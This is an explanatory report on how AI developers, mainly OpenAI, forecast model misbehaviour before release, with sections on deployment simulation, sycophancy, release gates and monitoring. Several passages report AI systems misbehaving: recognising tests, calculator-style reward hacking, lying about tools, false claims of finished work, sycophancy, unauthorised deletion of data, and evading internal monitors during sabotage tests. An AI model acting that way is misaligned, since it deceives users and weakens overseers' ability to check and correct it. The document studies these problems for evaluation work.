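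Models also often recognise tests. In March 2026, OpenAI described a stage in the training of o3, an earlier model, when it rewarded the model for solving hard problems and had not yet begun safety training. During this stage, the company gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it acts as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, it is relying on a cue, and the good behaviour may stop when that cue is absent.

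### The five steps

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The paper describes deployment simulation, a five-step method that replaces written test questions with real conversations.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
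3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each kind, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The simulation stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, continuing for several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

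The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers forecast the behaviour of the last three models and used GPT-5 only as a starting point. They tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and 9 kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

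### Predicting which problems get worse

A team about to release a model first wants to know which problems will become more common. The researchers compared the simulation with the company's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of the 27, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of at least 1.5 times.

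Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show a change. In the 13 comparisons, the simulation was right five times when the prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 16. The evidence for the simulation is therefore good but not overwhelming.

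### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of model and misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is fairly easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

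The researchers had preregistered a test of this simpler method. The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates more closely than GPT-5.2's rates did for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measured how unlikely the number of cases that graders later found was under each forecast, so common misbehaviour counted most. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

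| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that the model would make false claims about its tools three times as often. A team that relied on the old rate would have missed the increase. In the overall score, however, the loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the gain from this forecast, and the calculator forecast added another large loss.

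For eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than assuming the old rate would hold. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong when the rate changes a lot, and nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, when the model was already in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Neither set significantly beat the old rates. The second set did beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.006), but the team later found an error that had made those estimates worse, and correcting it weakened the result (p = 0.047). Because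 the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes, it does not treat the final figure as confirmation.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

To find out how much the simulation looks like a test, the researchers gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also had language models check the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while producing the replies. One check looked for statements that GPT-5.2 was in an alignment test, and another looked for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it. The traditional evaluations included published coding and mathematics benchmarks and tests for scheming and cheating.

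| Sign of test awareness | Real use | Simulation | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.03% |
| Reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.80% |

The detector relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms on real conversations came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

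In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a difference in style might reveal that the conversation is simulated. The experiment doesn't test whether this happens.

### The calculator habit

Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models sometimes used the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if they had run a search. A user could believe an answer came from the web when the model had only calculated it. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, or earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

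The researchers do not explain which fault in training rewarded the habit, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Training may have given credit for using the browser, and a calculation would have earned that credit without producing a source that the model had to cite.

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the models studied. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put the rate of deception in real use at 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Those figures include reward hacking, false claims about tools, invented facts and overconfident answers. OpenAI gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from a drop in calculator hacking.

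The researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations and ran their automated audit on the replies. The audit would have found calculator hacking before release, even though the behaviour was new in GPT-5.1. This is an advantage over a fixed set of tests, because nobody had thought to write a test for this behaviour. But the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. They regard the result as limited evidence that the audit would catch other new problems. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so it was not a second test of whether the method can catch one before release.

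Finding the habit was easier than predicting its rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The habit became about three times as common as it was in GPT-5.2, which had a rate of 11.0, while the forecast implied it would become 85% less common.

### Separating simulation errors from changes in use

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again, in the simulation. Any difference between that result and the actual rate comes from the simulation, because the model and the conversations are the same. Any difference between GPT-5.4's results on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own comes from the change in conversations. The two errors multiply:

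forecast ÷ actual rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ actual rate).

All the rates on the right except the last come from the simulation. Suppose the new model misbehaves in 6 of 100,000 simulated replies to old conversations and 12 of 100,000 simulated replies to new ones, and its actual rate is 10 per 100,000. The change in conversations halves the forecast and the simulation inflates it by a fifth, so the forecast is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times the actual rate. The two errors partly cancel because one lowers the forecast and the other raises it.

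For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The change in conversations therefore explains at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold calculator error, and the simulation accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it.

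A team can't do the full calculation until the new model has users, but it can check the simulation earlier by having the current model answer its own past conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that this check on GPT-5.5 found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then forecast changes by comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5. Errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out, but errors that affect only the new model remain, for instance if it uses a poorly simulated tool more often.

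That comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that false claims of finished work would fall by about 30%. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level without correcting for multiple tests, so with 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about two would appear significant by chance.

The fifth step has also proved hard to keep up. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had already described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. A company that wants a record of its accuracy would have to keep the old version of its simulation running long enough to score its forecasts.

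### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its replies. The chance that n independent replies contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a sample of 100,000 replies contains no cases, the true rate could still be up to 3 per 100,000. For a sample of a million, it could be up to 3 per million. If users send a model 100 million messages a day, that rate would produce 300 cases a day.

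OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 replies would miss behaviour at that rate 37% of the time, and a team would need about 600,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Teams still need stress tests that try to provoke rare but catastrophic failures.

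An audit often needs more than one case to reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. Misbehaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, and very rarely fewer than ten. The audit could therefore rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above that rate, which is nearly seven times the 3/n bound for the same sample.

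The 3/n bound also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. An unrealistic simulation can cause a larger error. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the simulation of GPT-5.4 had underestimated the same behavior by a factor of 21.

### Simulating the tools an agent uses

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, for example to read files, run programs or send network requests. Recreating every file, program and service those calls used is often impractical. Testing an unreleased model on live systems instead would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets.

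*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. If the new model runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any error message. It can also run some commands on the copied code.

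To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds. A perfect simulation would give 50%, but so would a judge too unskilled to tell the difference. The researchers tried to rule this out by improving the judge's instructions along with the simulator's. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 42%, so the judge could sometimes tell them apart.

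The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol has some support from real use. The simulation predicted that the model would take serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff began to use the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% when several models originally did the work. Some of Astra's better behaviour might therefore be a response to the test. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes test awareness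 a less likely explanation, although it can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning.

### What the graders can miss

Every rate in a deployment simulation is the rate at which a grader flags replies. The fifth step can't reveal a grader's consistent mistakes, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the figure used to check it. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts before and after release, the forecast can match that figure exactly even though both are half the true rate.

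Mistakes can also affect one model more than another. Before the replay, software removes personal details from the conversations. OpenAI suspected that this step caused false alarms about fabricated facts at different rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

For GPT-5.5, the company tested the grader used on coding tasks. The grader flagged 97.6% of clearly serious cases at the right level, but there were only 21 such cases. It did the same for 69% of 63 borderline cases. The company then simulated new kinds of misbehaviour by removing the description of one known kind at a time from the grader's instructions. The grader still rated 95% of serious cases as at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half as serious. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated serious, so many new problems could have been rated moderate and gone unread.

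Graders often need the model's written reasoning to tell a lie from an honest mistake. For example, a claim counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model knew it was doubtful. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. Serious flags could therefore have fallen partly because the grader no longer recognises some cases. A team can reduce this risk by also grading actions without the reasoning, at least for misbehaviour that leaves visible traces, such as a deleted file.

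### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using the forecasts, the researchers correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

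Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Public conversations are therefore good enough for a rough outside check on a chatbot. They may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since the conversations came from ChatGPT's technology. They also contain little of the tool use that coding agents need.

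### Past conversations and new uses

The most serious objection to replaying past conversations is that they don't include requests people had no reason to make at the time. When a model gains a new tool or becomes much more capable, people start using it for new things. Similarly, replaying last year's X-rays through Model M would not show what happens when the scanners change.

The GPT-5 results suggest that the problem is modest between similar models, since changes in the conversations accounted for errors of at most about 2.5-fold in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Misbehaviour rates also varied while the same model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of it. The researchers suggest using the newest conversations available, but they do not claim that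 the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Before a new tool reaches users, a team can write sample requests for it or ask its own staff to try it. Staff may use it differently from the public, as OpenAI acknowledges about its internal coding tasks. The first representative conversations come from the first users outside the company, so a small initial release also supplies conversations for the next simulation.

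## Deciding on release and checking with real users

A team that has run all these checks may have dozens of results for one model, and few models do well on every test. A release gate is a result that a model must reach before release. Other results inform the decision but don't settle it. For the X-ray classifier, the gates should cover every cue the hospital expects to change, such as the scanner mark. If the model is weak on films from a machine the hospital has no plans to buy, the team can document the weakness instead of setting a gate for it.

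### From the cost of an error to a pass mark

Suppose the model would replace the duty doctor's first reading of each film, and the hospital considers a missed pneumonia as harmful as ten false alarms. In 1,000 films, half of them showing pneumonia, the doctors miss 60 cases and raise 40 false alarms. Their cost is 60 × 10 + 40 = 640. A model with the same error rate e on sick and healthy patients has a cost of

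500e × 10 + 500e × 1 = 5,500e.

This is less than 640 if e is below 11.6%, so the pass mark is 88.4% accuracy. F and the doctors are both right 90% of the time, but F passes because fewer of its errors are missed pneumonias. If the hospital counted both kinds of error equally, the pass mark would be 90% and F would be no better than the doctors.

M also passes on the held-out films. On films where the mark agrees with the diagnosis only half the time, M's accuracy is 66% and its cost is 1,870, nearly three times the doctors'. M's accuracy in per cent is 36 + 60q, where q is the share of films on which the mark and the diagnosis agree, so M passes only if q is at least 0.873. At its own hospital q is 0.9, so M could become worse than the doctors it replaced if the hospital began treating a few more pneumonia patients outside the ward.

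F also beats the pass mark by only 1.6 points. The team would need about 1,300 films to bring the margin of error down to that size.

### What to do about Model M

Trying to repair M by covering the mark on each film before M reads it would make M more dangerous, because M treats a missing mark as a sign of health. It would miss 320 of the 500 pneumonia cases, compared with the doctors' 60. Covering the mark helps only if the developers also cover it in the training films and retrain. The retrained model is a new model, so it has to go through every test again.

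The hospital could restrict M to its own films and have the software stop whenever a file header shows an unfamiliar machine. On those films, M's cost is 550, lower than the doctors'. But its errors are concentrated among pneumonia patients without the mark. M misses 32 of these 50 patients, while the doctors would miss about six if they did equally well on all pneumonia patients.

A radiologist could catch many of these errors by reviewing every unmarked film that M classifies as healthy, but that would mean reading 464 of every 1,000 films. Reviewing only the films on which M has low confidence would take less time, but it could miss these errors because M's confidence can be just as high when its prediction depends on the mark as when it depends on the lungs.

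Accepting and documenting a shortcut makes sense if it does little harm or every alternative is worse. The document should state which changes would end the acceptance, such as a new scanner on the ward. The hospital should reject M and take F to a shadow run, because F has the same held-out accuracy without the fault. Without F, the choice would be harder, because M would reduce harm on average but increase it for patients treated outside the ward.

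### Who may overrule a test result

Companies sometimes release models that have become worse on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on difficult requests involving threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released it anyway and published its reasons. For threatening hate speech, an earlier OpenAI model had scored about the same. For sexual exploitation, researchers read the answers and judged the violations to be minor. The second reason is better because it concerns the harm itself, while a similar score from an earlier model shows only that the company had accepted the problem before.

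The person at the hospital who can overrule a failed gate should not be responsible for delivering the model on time. That person should record the reason for overruling it, any limits on the model's use, and a date for reconsidering the decision. Lowering the pass mark after seeing the score also overrules the gate, so it needs the same record.

The team also needs a rule for what to do when a model passes every gate but experienced testers still have doubts. OpenAI faced this situation in April 2025.

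### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the April 25 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The April 25 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

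The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. The results generally looked good.
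- Expert testers talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations could block a release. They concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress.
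- An A/B test gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The company released the model because the numbers were favourable, despite testers' vague unease.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

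OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is harsher, contrasting the decision to launch despite recognised issues with the company's public promises of rigorous measurement. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that models often seem odd to testers in ways that are hard to pin down. Blocking a release whenever testers feel uneasy would therefore stop many good updates.

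A team can investigate a doubt with a quick test instead of ignoring it or letting it block the release. The testers could have spent a day writing prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan or wants support for an unfair grudge. Other people could then have compared the old and new models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update was too urgent for this.

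### Why the A/B test had the same blind spot as training

An A/B test gives the new model to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. OpenAI's test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. One of the new rewards used in training also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this respect the A/B test was like a held-out test, because it collected the same kind of judgment as in training, but from new users.

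The chatbot's cue was agreeableness, which usually goes with a good answer because people tend to like helpful replies. A conflict case arises when a user would be better off hearing that a plan is foolish. In the hospital example, conflict films have correct labels, so M's errors on them count against it, but in the chatbot's conflict cases the user may reward the wrong answer, and the error then counts in the model's favour.

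Suppose the new model flatters users in an extra 5% of replies, and users approve of 90% of flattering replies but 70% of ordinary ones. Overall approval rises by 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point, so the fault looks like an improvement in the A/B test. A larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Lambert quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. In both the buttons and the trial, the same person did the two tasks. The remedy is to have someone else judge a random sample of the trial's conversations against a written description of sycophancy.

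### How OpenAI's commitments have fared

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat deception, invented facts, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on rough measures or testers' judgment even if an A/B test looked good. It also promised to weigh hands-on testing more heavily, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

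OpenAI had sycophancy tests in place within months. According to the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, the sycophancy score on fixed test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The A/B measurement is more useful because it used real traffic and did not depend on whether users liked the replies.

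OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This is a direct way to reduce the behaviour, but it could recreate the original problem if the same scorer is used for training and testing. A model could learn to avoid the phrases the scorer detects and still give in to users in subtler ways. People who did not design the scorer should therefore judge some of the conversations. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users found the flattery as bad as ever, while a journalist's five informal tests suggested otherwise. Neither the users' impressions nor the journalist's tests are strong evidence.

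In October 2025, OpenAI added more tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Researchers were already studying such reliance in April, but not as part of the release process.

The record on blocking releases is mixed. GPT-5.1 Thinking reached users later in 2025 with a much higher deception rate than its successor, and the goblin habit persisted through several releases, although a verbal tic is a far smaller problem than flattery. OpenAI gave the clearest sign of change on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

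This model had improved in another respect. It was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a task, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. A single average over both behaviours could have hidden the decline, so each needs its own gate.

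### Shadow runs, staged rollouts and A/B tests

| Check | Who receives the new answers | Shortcuts it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Only the testers | Cues that already fail on live cases | Cues that still work at that site, and users' reactions |
| Staged rollout | A growing number of users or sites | Cues that work at one site and fail at the next | Faults that nobody recognises |
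| A/B test | A random share of users | Shortcuts that change a measured outcome | Faults that users like |

In a shadow run, the hospital can compare the model's answers with those of the duty doctors without waiting for a confirmed diagnosis. Doctors as accurate as F would disagree with M about as often as F does, on 18% of films at the first hospital and on 37% at a hospital where the mark is no better than chance. A few hundred films would show the difference between these rates. The doctors must answer before they see M's answer, since they may otherwise go along with it.

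A shadow run is less useful for a chatbot. Testers can read the new model's replies, as they can in a deployment simulation, but the user sees and answers only the old model's. Testers therefore can't learn whether weeks of agreeable replies from the new model would make someone rely on it.

What a staged rollout can reveal depends on which sites and users come first. Five wards that share M's scanners provide little more evidence than one, so the second site should differ in the listed cues. Early users may also differ from later ones. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations in an access program, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Such a group can examine security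 in depth but is less likely to notice how the model responds to a lonely teenager.

Like a small deployment simulation, a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs in 1 of 2,000 interactions, the chance that it never occurs in 3,000 trial interactions is

(1 − 1/2,000)^3,000 = 22%.

Someone also has to recognise it. If people notice and report only one occurrence in ten, the chance of getting no report rises to

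(1 − 1/20,000)^3,000 = 86%.

The trial would then need about 60,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of producing at least one report. Having trained reviewers read a sample is often cheaper than enlarging the trial, because reviewers can recognise more of the faults than users, who may notice almost no cases of sycophancy, for example.

The GPT-4o rollout went from its first users to everyone in about a day, and the problem was clear two days later. Pausing at a small share of users might have limited the harm, but the problem might also have gone unnoticed, because the people in the A/B test had already used the update without raising an alarm.

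### Monitoring when the right answers come late or never

After release, the hospital may wait weeks for confirmed diagnoses. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases has fallen by more than an agreed margin m.

1. The supplier sets aside labelled cases that it used for neither training nor testing. For each one it records signals from the model's output, such as its highest probability and the gap between its top two answers.
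2. It fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that uses these signals to estimate the probability that the classifier is right.
3. It averages the estimates over the labelled test set and over the user's new cases. These averages stand in for accuracy.
4. A statistical test starts from the assumption that the new average is lower by more than m. If the data contradict this strongly enough, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

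This is called a non-inferiority test. When there is too little data, its result is "inconclusive", whereas an ordinary test for a difference would pass the model because it found none.

Suppose the margin is 5 points, the estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the hospital has 1,000 test films and 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

20 × √(1/1,000 + 1/500) = 1.1 points.

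To pass at the 5% level, the model's estimated drop must be at least 1.645 × 1.1 = 1.8 points smaller than the margin, so the model would pass with a drop of 2 points but not with a drop of 4. With just 50 new films, the estimated drop would have to be below about 0.2 points.

On satellite images of land use, accuracy fell by more than 3 points in 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments. With a margin of zero, the filter never returned "suitable" in these cases, and it often returned "inconclusive" when accuracy had risen by less than 3 points. The experiments reuse 46 batches of images and three trained models in many combinations, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

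Like other estimates based on confidence, the filter fails on M at the second hospital. The estimated drop is zero, so the filter returns "suitable" although M's accuracy there is only 66%. Pouget and colleagues prove that the false-alarm guarantee (here, a limit on wrongly returning "suitable") depends on knowing how far the estimates are from the true accuracy. They suggest labelling a small sample of the user's cases from time to time and correcting the margin:

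m′ = m + (estimated − true accuracy on test data) − (estimated − true accuracy on user data).

For M this gives 5 + (90 − 90) − (90 − 66) = −19. M would pass only if its estimated accuracy rose from 90% to more than 109%, which is impossible. The paper's experiments did not use the correction, because labels from users may be unavailable or unrepresentative.

The labelled sample would expose M without any filter. The correction is useful for later, unlabelled batches from the same hospital, as long as the error in the estimates stays the same. A new scanner could change that error, in which case the hospital would have to label films again. With a sample of 100 and a true accuracy of 90%, the correction is uncertain by about 6 points, which is more than the margin. Pouget and colleagues limit their method to average accuracy and warn that it doesn't cover uses where the worst cases matter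 most.

The hospital can get a faster warning about a cue already on the list by tracking the machine numbers in the file headers, and it can stop the model on the day a new scanner appears. A radiologist can also read a random sample of films every month to look for cues that nobody listed.

A company may never learn whether its chatbot's advice about a divorce was right, so it has to rely on complaints and on reviewers or other models that read samples of conversations. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but it found that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. This kind of monitoring therefore needs its own planted faults to measure how many it catches.

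### Turning an incident into a permanent test

If M fails after the ward replaces its scanner, the developers should save the films it misread and test every later version on them. Those films alone are a narrow test, because a new version could learn to ignore the old mark and rely on the new one. The developers should therefore state the general failure, that an irrelevant mark changed the diagnosis, and build variants with different marks, positions and patients. They should confirm that M fails the new test and F passes it, and keep some variants out of training.

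OpenAI did something similar after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is hard or impossible. It also required Astra to pass a set of alignment tests before using it internally, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains, and it reruns attacks that got past earlier models' safeguards. In one set of these attacks, half the prompts came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data, which helps show whether the model learned more than the attacks in its training data.

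A test like this can become too familiar. Six days after publishing Astra's results, OpenAI clarified how the incident-based test related to training and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A test can also become too easy. OpenAI's standard set for disallowed content stopped distinguishing between models, so the company built a harder one from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The old set is still worth running to catch faults that return, but a perfect score on it no longer shows progress.

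### Learning from use and the harm to the first users

Some faults appear only once people use a model. OpenAI writes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that its testing had not focused on this use. Testing on the previous year's uses would not have fully prepared the company for that change. The case for an early release is that it reveals such uses while few people depend on the model.

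Any faults in a newly released model harm its first users, who often don't know they are part of a trial. At 100 million messages a day, a fault in 1 of 2,000 replies affects 50,000 replies a day. Restoring the old model stops the fault but does not undo an impulsive decision someone made on the new model's advice. A volunteer trial is fairer, although volunteers may be less vulnerable than the people most at risk.

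For the X-ray classifier, delay also has a cost. While F runs in the shadows, the doctors' cost is 640 per 1,000 films instead of F's 550, a loss of 90. But if the hospital releases a model at once and it turns out to behave like M at a site where the mark is no better than chance, the cost is 1,870, or 1,230 more than the doctors'. If the chance of this is s, a shadow run of 1,000 films is worthwhile when

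1,230s > 90(1 − s),

which means when s is above about 7%. After so many published models have failed at new hospitals, few teams could justify a lower estimate for a model they had tested at only one.

A hospital can also learn almost everything it needs from a shadow run, because the patient's disease does not depend on the model's answer. It therefore has little reason to let an untested classifier make decisions. A chatbot company learns less from a shadow run, because users respond to what the model writes, and the company can withdraw a bad version within a day. For tasks such as drafting an email, these differences support releasing the model earlier, at first to a small group and with reviewers reading samples. When people ask the same chatbot about chest pain or suicide, a wrong answer can cause harm as irreversible as that from a missed pneumonia, so those uses need release criteria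 closer to the hospital's.
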